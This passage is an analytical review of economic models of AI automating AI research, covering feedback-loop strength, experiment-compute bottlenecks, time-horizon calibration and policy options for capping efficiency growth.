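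The conclusion depends heavily on the returns. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the Epoch AI review's guess, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls below 8% per point. A true fourfold gain would then be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 50%.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If AI made staff 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points and brought the total to four times over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 16% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

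They cite two recent signs of this. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's result is evidence of better work. OpenAI's figure measures resources used, though it does show that the company considers the work worth a great deal of compute. If progress doesn't speed up in proportion, a large increase in research input means lower returns.

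As a second check, the formula for effective AI researchers implies that if companies divide their budgets well, the gain in research effort per point equals *γ* times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With *γ* at its upper value of 0.3, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. With *γ* at 0.15, the gain would fall just short even if all research spending went to running AI researchers. No one outside the companies knows the share, but half would be a lot for firms that also pay for staff and experiments.

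An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it where AI improves some parts of a system much more than others. As with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, improving one part can save no more than the resources that part uses. Code for graphics chips is also limited by the chip's maximum speed, so a program that already runs at 50% of that maximum can at most double its speed.

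Training compute may impose another limit. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that some inventions help mainly at large scale suggests a formula such as

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further achieves nothing until the company buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case. They also suggest that developers may have found inventions suited to large runs because they expected to keep building larger ones. On a fixed budget, they might look for different inventions.

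### Experiments as a bottleneck

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a million AI researchers on a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If *σ* is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, and the threshold for returns stays at one. If *σ* is below one, compute eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu show that endless acceleration then requires *φ* to be above one. But if *φ* were above one, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

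A value below one still leaves room for a large burst. If labour and compute have equal weight and *λ* is one, unlimited AI labour multiplies the rate of progress by at most

2^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | about 300 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

The second row agrees with the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. At 32 times the present rate, a year of progress would take 11 days, although the rate would fall again as ideas got harder to find. Progress over the next few years therefore depends on how far the elasticity *σ* is below one. At 0.9, the limit on acceleration would be distant, but at 0.5 the acceleration would end almost at once.

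#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that companies used about 2.6% more compute per researcher for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

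The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers who want to improve a leading model may need trial runs close to its size, so Whitfill and Wu divide each company's research compute by the compute used to train its models. Experiments can become more expensive even as compute gets cheaper. If each calculation becomes ten times cheaper but leading training runs become 1,000 times larger, a full-size experiment costs 100 times more. In the data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't easily replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more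 experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. They are based on 27 yearly observations, and for lack of better data Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. At OpenAI in 2024, it was about nine times training compute, according to the estimate mentioned earlier. The error would cancel out of the calculation if the true ratio were constant, but not if it changed over time. This problem affects the second version more, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong.

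The favourable estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of one. By the formula above, a value of 0.89 would still allow a speed-up of about 300 times.

#### Replies to the objection

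Better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for automated researchers. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many trials of that model. Labour and experiments then double together, so neither limits the other, and the threshold for returns is again one for any value of *σ*.

This reply works if the trials can stay at the same level of capability. In Whitfill and Wu's second version they can't, because the company also uses the new algorithm to train a stronger leading model, and a full-size trial of that model takes as many chips as before. The reply is therefore stronger for gains in efficiency than for gains in task performance. A company can keep testing models of today's capability if it wants to run today's AI researchers with less compute, but it may need increasingly demanding trials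 if it wants the next model to do things no model has done.

Another reply is that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude and neither input has become a hard limit, whereas a low *σ* predicts that one would have. This is persuasive when the input is raw compute, but less so when the input is the number of full-size experiments. Leading models grew along with compute, so that number may have changed little.

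AI researchers might also learn more from small trials. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 trials with the compute needed for one large run. If a ten-thousandth were enough, the same chips could run ten times as many trials. Each such improvement raises the limit only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones to remove the bottleneck.

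Companies could settle much of the uncertainty about how labour and compute affect research progress by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues recommend such experiments but expect them to be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

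### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress and thinks AI will eventually improve itself without human help. But he doubts this would produce runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each further gain is harder to achieve.

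Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. He calculates from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times longer. He also cites Anthropic's data, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

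The factor of 16 is uncertain, partly because the four hours come from a rule of thumb that converts ECI points into task length. Using Claude Mythos Preview's estimated three hours on METR's tasks instead would make the gap 12-fold. The tasks also differ, as Naam acknowledges, and when a researcher steps in to save time, the model might still have succeeded alone. Still, the gap is large enough to show that benchmark results overstate how long these models can work alone on real research.

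The loop does not require models to work alone, however. If a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, a person who checks each result in three minutes and redoes the failures spends an average of 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes per task instead of 15. The work is then 2.5 times faster despite the model's short horizon. Naam's evidence counts strongly against fully autonomous research in the near future, but it is much weaker evidence about how strong the loop is.

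The lack of improvement up to July is more relevant, because the strength of the loop depends on how much each better model adds to research. If the models improved over those months while their success rate on research tasks stayed the same, the extra capability did little for research. But researchers may have given the better models harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models became more useful.

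The condition from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is an independent check on the factor of 5 to 10. The table keeps returns at one and the rise at 16 ECI points, and varies only how much AI has sped up research. The three lowest speed-ups come from the earlier calculation based on METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Research speed-up from AI | Strength of the loop (1 is needed) | How many times stronger it must be |
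|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff survey) | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2.1 times | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1.6 times (central estimate) | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.2 times | 0.07 | 14 |

The central estimate is at the lower end of Naam's range, so the figure reasonably describes the average loop since early 2025. But it is not robust, because returns of 2.1 would cut the shortfall from 5.2 to 2.5. The loop may also be stronger now than its average over that period.

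A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress while staff and compute keep growing. In the same model, a loop of strength *s*, where 1 is the minimum needed for the loop to sustain itself, eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1 / (1 − *s*). Progress would be 25% faster than without the loop at *s* = 0.2, and twice as fast at *s* = 0.5.

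## A growth model that separates efficiency from the share of tasks automated

Karthik Tadepalli's growth model, which the research institute GovAI released as a pre-print in October 2026, describes each AI system with two numbers, its efficiency and its automated task share. Suppose one system needs so little compute that a company can run a million copies, but it can do only half of the tasks in AI research. Another can do all of them, but needs so much compute that the company can run only ten copies. A model with a single measure of AI progress could give both systems the same value.

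Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) separates the share of research tasks that AI performs from its productivity at those tasks. Tadepalli uses this distinction to derive two conditions for a software intelligence explosion and checks them against data. The check requires an estimate of how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable, which two researchers at METR consider the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop.

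### Research as a set of tasks

A company in the model has a fixed number of human researchers, *L*, and a fixed amount of inference compute. People can do every research task, but AI can do only a fraction of them, *α*, called the automated task share. Multiplying the company's compute by the efficiency of its AI gives *X*, the number of human researchers whose work the AI could do on those tasks.

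The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for neglect of another. If AI writes ten times as much code but people still have to interpret every result, research doesn't go ten times faster. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61.

If the company divides its people and AI among the tasks in the best way, its research output is

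*R* = [*α*^(1/*σ*) · *X*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*σ*) · *L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

This holds as long as each automated task gets at least as much labour as each human-only task. If AI can do so many tasks that each would get less AI labour than a human-only task gets human labour, people return to some of the automated tasks, and output is *L* + *X*.

The table applies the formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers. Output is the number of people needed to achieve the same results without AI.

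| Automated task share | AI labour, in researchers | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,720 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 4,770 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 5,910 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 20,100 |

Making the AI ten times as efficient raises output by 75%, and automating most of the remaining tasks raises it by only 10%, but doing both raises it more than sevenfold.

### Why both conditions must hold

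Research output adds to a stock of technology, *A*, through an equation like the one Charles Jones published in 1995, so improvements get harder to find as *A* grows. A 1% rise in *A* raises efficiency by *η*% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by *μ*%. That share approaches zero but never reaches it, so AI never automates research completely.

The model has two returns ratios:

efficiency returns = *λη* / *β*

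automation returns = *λμ* / ((1 − *σ*) · *β*).

Here *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *λ* again allows for duplicated work. The efficiency returns are the familiar returns to research, applied to inference compute. The automation returns are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, where the ceiling is what the company could achieve with unlimited AI labour:

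*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

The ceiling is 5,910 for the company with half its tasks automated. An explosion requires both ratios to exceed one, because the lower ratio eventually determines the growth rate.

When only the efficiency returns exceed one, the AI becomes more efficient faster than ideas get harder to find, but too much of the work still requires people. Output approaches the ceiling, which rises too slowly for progress to keep accelerating. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the sectors that improve slowest come to dominate total cost.

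When automation returns exceed one and efficiency returns do not, the company keeps finding new tasks for its AI but has too few AI researchers to do them. With 2,000 AI researchers, output stays at 3,000 whether AI can do 90% of the tasks or 99%. In the model, only efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers when compute is fixed.

### The time horizon as a measure of automation

No one has a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon to estimate the growth of the automated share. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a probability of 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

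The method assumes that a task's length determines its difficulty, and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. Tadepalli also assumes that long tasks follow a power law, so that the human-only share is proportional to

1 / *h*^*k*,

where *h* is the horizon and *k* says how quickly long tasks become rare. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining human work. If people still have to do 40% of the work, one doubling reduces that to 16% and a second to 6.5%.

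The estimate of *k* comes from 96 of METR's tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took longer than four hours, and those determine the result. Including all 27 tasks longer than one hour lowers *k* to 0.52, and a doubling of the horizon then automates only 30% of the remaining work. The longest task took 18.5 hours, so the sample contains no months-long research projects. Leaving them out makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which probably makes *k* too high.

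The formula can also be checked against what AI does today. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the sample. A model with a 40-hour horizon, about what press reports attributed to the best models in November 2026, should leave people with

0.74 × (40 / 4)^(−1.31) = 3.6%

of the work. Yet Anthropic's data show no research tasks that Claude completes autonomously. METR's tasks clearly differ from real AI research. They have automatic scoring, a well-defined scope and little outside context.

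This discrepancy matters less than it seems, because the calibration uses only the growth rate of the horizon. A model might manage 40-hour benchmark tasks but only one-hour research tasks, and the calculation would still work if both horizons doubled equally often. With the other inputs unchanged, the automation returns stay above one as long as the horizon on real research doubles at least once every 15 months. The horizon on METR's tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

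Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so it doesn't matter that METR's tasks omit most of the economy. However, the tests also omit some narrow capabilities, such as deciding which idea deserves a large experiment, because they are hard to score.

### The calibration

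No one can observe *η*, *μ* or *β* directly. But if research input and technology both grew at steady rates in the past, these quantities cancel out and leave ratios of growth rates. Tadepalli needs six inputs. The first three are annual logarithmic rates, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, per year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
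| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Task-length exponent, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, *σ* | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency returns are

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The automation returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45,

or 3.47 with the rounded inputs shown here. The factor of 0.46 removes the part of horizon growth that came from larger training runs, since the model holds compute fixed.

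At these values, doubling cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Each must at least double to sustain the next doubling, so the automation condition holds by a wide margin and the efficiency condition only barely.

Returns of 1.07 produce an explosion by definition, but a slow one. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the tenth takes about eight months. All ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 8.2 years, compared with ten years at returns of exactly one.

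### The simulation

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the automation condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% describes the chosen ranges, which come from noisy data about past AI development, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. It also depends on the inputs varying independently, except for growth in research staff, which enters both ratios. If the same software advances drive both efficiency and time horizons, both conditions would hold at once more often, and the share could rise to at most 56%, which is how often the efficiency condition holds.

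The median automation return in the simulation is 2.01, below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for *k* and *σ* extend much further below their baselines than above them. No single input can make the automation condition fail while the others stay at baseline. The lowest value of *σ* gives returns of 1.35, and the lowest value of *k* gives 1.37.

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. This result is firmer than the 49% because it depends only on which ratio is smaller, not on whether either exceeds one.

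Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if one input were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The rest depends on how the efficiency rate combines with the other inputs. When the efficiency rate was in the slowest fifth, none of the draws produced an explosion, while 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth.

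### Testing the efficiency rate

The baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on inference costs and a sixth on each of the others. The last column of the next table uses the highest growth rate in Tadepalli's range for research input, which also counts compute for experiments.

| What the estimate measures | Rate | Efficiency returns, staff only | Efficiency returns, with experiment compute |
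|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cost of a fixed score | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Pretraining compute | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The choice of weights alone can change the conclusion. If all four estimates are weighted equally, the average rate is 0.79 and the efficiency returns fall to 0.92.

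The estimate of 0.09 is an outlier, but it is the only one that excludes gains that depend on growing training runs, and a company with fixed compute can't count on those gains. However, Gundlach and colleagues measured it on training rather than inference, and only for methods up to 2023. It is therefore a serious reason to suspect that the model's efficiency rate is too high, but a poor estimate of the rate itself.

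The simulation almost never draws a rate as low as 0.09, because it uses a single distribution around 0.92 that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. This has little effect on the headline result. By a rough calculation, drawing from the four sources separately, in proportion to their weights, would put the efficiency returns above one in about 57% of draws instead of 56%.

The rate of 1.17 measures the right quantity, but it is estimated from the prices of a few open-weight models. It may also include savings that depend on growing training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress. Developers can also lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can reduce inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company with a fixed amount of compute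 could do this only by taking compute away from other uses. If more than about a quarter of the measured gain came from extra training compute, the rest would be too small to give efficiency returns above one.

Other evidence suggests the rate could be higher. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. The fastest decline would imply an efficiency return of about 4 and the slowest about 0.6, though both figures still include the effects of hardware and competition. AI research would use models with scores near the top of the range, where costs fall fastest, but those savings may also depend most on having a larger model to learn from.

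#### Staff growth and mismatched periods

The denominator is uncertain too. Tadepalli measures staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022. The inference prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the other three efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012. A ratio of growth rates is meaningful only if both rates cover the same period, because faster hiring after 2022 can't have caused efficiency gains before then.

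It is also unclear whose research to count. A leading company uses ideas from the whole field, and Tadepalli notes that the sector's research and engineering staff grows by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. The choice of research input can therefore change the result from well below one to far above it, even with an efficiency rate of 0.92.

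The calculation assumes that AI did little of the research in the period it covers, which may not hold for later data. If AI does a growing share of the work, research input grows faster than the number of staff, so dividing by staff growth overstates the returns.

#### A faster time horizon

The time horizon doubled every 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update. At that rate, the automation returns rise from 3.45 to about 4.1, but the efficiency returns stay at 1.07. Faster growth in task performance therefore doesn't make an explosion much more likely in this model, because the automation condition already holds in 85% of draws.

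### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so experiments can never become a bottleneck. The last column of the table of efficiency estimates counts experiment compute as a research input, which corrects the past growth rate but doesn't limit future growth. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't determine how tight a limit experiments would impose.

Tadepalli's equations also give little weight to superhuman research judgement. Suppose that choosing research directions takes 5% of research hours, and AI becomes infinitely good at it. In the model, total research output can then rise by at most

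1 / 0.95^(1/0.39) = 1.14,

or 14%, even if people stop doing that task and move to the others. This follows from treating the choice of direction as one task among many. In reality, a better choice can make all the later work more valuable. A team that avoids a year of useless experiments has gained far more than the hours it spent choosing. The model is therefore too pessimistic if AI can develop such judgement.

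The model also counts gains in quality as efficiency, but the efficiency data can miss them, so the true efficiency returns could be higher than 1.07. Nobody can correct the figure for this yet, because there is no agreed way to convert quality into quantity.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take nearly the opposite view of what limits AI research. They liken improvements in a program to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while agents pick faster but can reach only those below a certain height. Agents are so abundant that each new generation soon picks everything within its reach.

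If *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are how fast each finds improvements per dollar, the share still to be found is

*λ* · e^(−*r*_H · *x*_H − *r*_A · *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) · e^(−*r*_H · *x*_H).

Here *λ* is the share of improvements that agents can reach, not the duplication exponent in Tadepalli's model. The second term doesn't depend on spending on agents, so agents alone can never find more than a share *λ* of the improvements.

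Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. People working alone would find 63% with $1 million. The best plan is to spend the first $358,000 on agents, which find half of all the improvements, and the rest on people. People alone would need $693,000 to find half. With a budget of about $900,000, agents alone would find the same share of improvements as people alone, so this is the agents' expenditure horizon.

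If the agents become twice as efficient, the best plan is to stop after spending $260,000, when they have found 56% of the improvements. If their efficiency stays the same but their reach grows from 60% to 80%, the best plan is to continue until they have found 75%. In this example, the wider reach helps more than doubling efficiency.

Progress in the apple-picking model comes in jumps. Each new generation of agents quickly finds what it can, and then people do most of the work until the next one arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to look smoother, because companies release models often and agents help people with their work.

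In a second version of the model, the improvements found so far determine how far the next generation can reach. Agents can then sustain progress without people if enough undiscovered improvements lie just above their current reach. Suppose that raising their reach by one point exposes 2% of all improvements, and each 1% found raises the next generation's reach by 0.6 points. A one-point rise then leads to a rise of 1.2 points, and the rises keep growing. If each point exposed only 1%, the next rise would be 0.6 points and later rises would shrink toward zero. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept, and no one has measured what share of improvements each point exposes.

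#### Whether AI labour is abundant

In both models, extra AI labour is of little use once AI has done everything it can. An example from Tadepalli's model is the company whose output stays below 5,910 however many AI researchers it runs. The models differ on whether companies are near that point.

METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun supports the apple-picking model, since the agents' gains levelled off well before their budgets ran out. But trials in that contest are unusually cheap, and OpenAI's growing use of research compute for coding models suggests that more AI labour is still worthwhile for the company's wider research.

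The models also describe different kinds of work. One covers improvements to a program, each of which can be found only once. The other covers tasks that recur in every project, such as running experiments, fixing code and reading results. Both models can be right about the same company, because AI labour can be abundant for tuning a well-studied program but scarce for the rest of the company's research.

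### Whether to slow efficiency gains first

Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow frontier AI could focus on limiting efficiency returns. If rules kept these returns at or below one, no explosion could occur in the model, however fast automation progressed. That would require a cut of about 6% from baseline. Automation returns would have to fall by 69%, from 3.45 to 1.07, before the eventual pace changed.

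The 6% figure is no more reliable than the efficiency returns of 1.07 used to calculate it. If the returns are 1.36, the required reduction is 26%, and at 2.52, the top of the simulation's 95% interval, it is 60%. If the returns are already below one, no cap is needed to prevent an explosion. A 6% cut also wouldn't slow progress much, lengthening the time for a thousandfold gain only from 8.2 years to ten.

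Tadepalli's comparison of the two policies applies to the long run, and the short run can look different. If the company with half its tasks automated has 2,000 AI researchers, software progress at the baseline rates initially raises its research output nearly twice as fast through automation as through efficiency. If it has only 1,000 AI researchers, further automation adds nothing at first, so all the gain comes from efficiency. To decide which kind of progress to slow first, regulators would need to know how much AI labour a company has relative to its staff and its automated task share.

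Compute isn't fixed in practice either. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If companies keep using the same share of chips to run AI researchers, effective compute grows about 8.3-fold a year at the baseline rate of efficiency growth. Slowing efficiency growth by 6% would reduce that to 7.8-fold. A cap on efficiency would therefore do little to slow overall progress unless governments also limited the growth of compute.

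Such a cap would be hard to design. In the model, efficiency and the share of tasks automated both rise with the same stock of technology, and the policy has to weaken one of these links without affecting the other. Real research can rarely be separated this way, because a developer can often use the same discovery for either purpose. A ban on releasing cheaper models wouldn't stop a company from using them internally, where they would matter most for recursive self-improvement.

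Inspectors would also have to measure what they were limiting, but estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17, and AI companies publish almost nothing about the inference compute they use for research. Regulators could start by requiring developers to report how much inference compute each new model needs for a fixed set of research tasks. This requirement would be far easier to enforce than a cap, and it would reduce the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's calculation.
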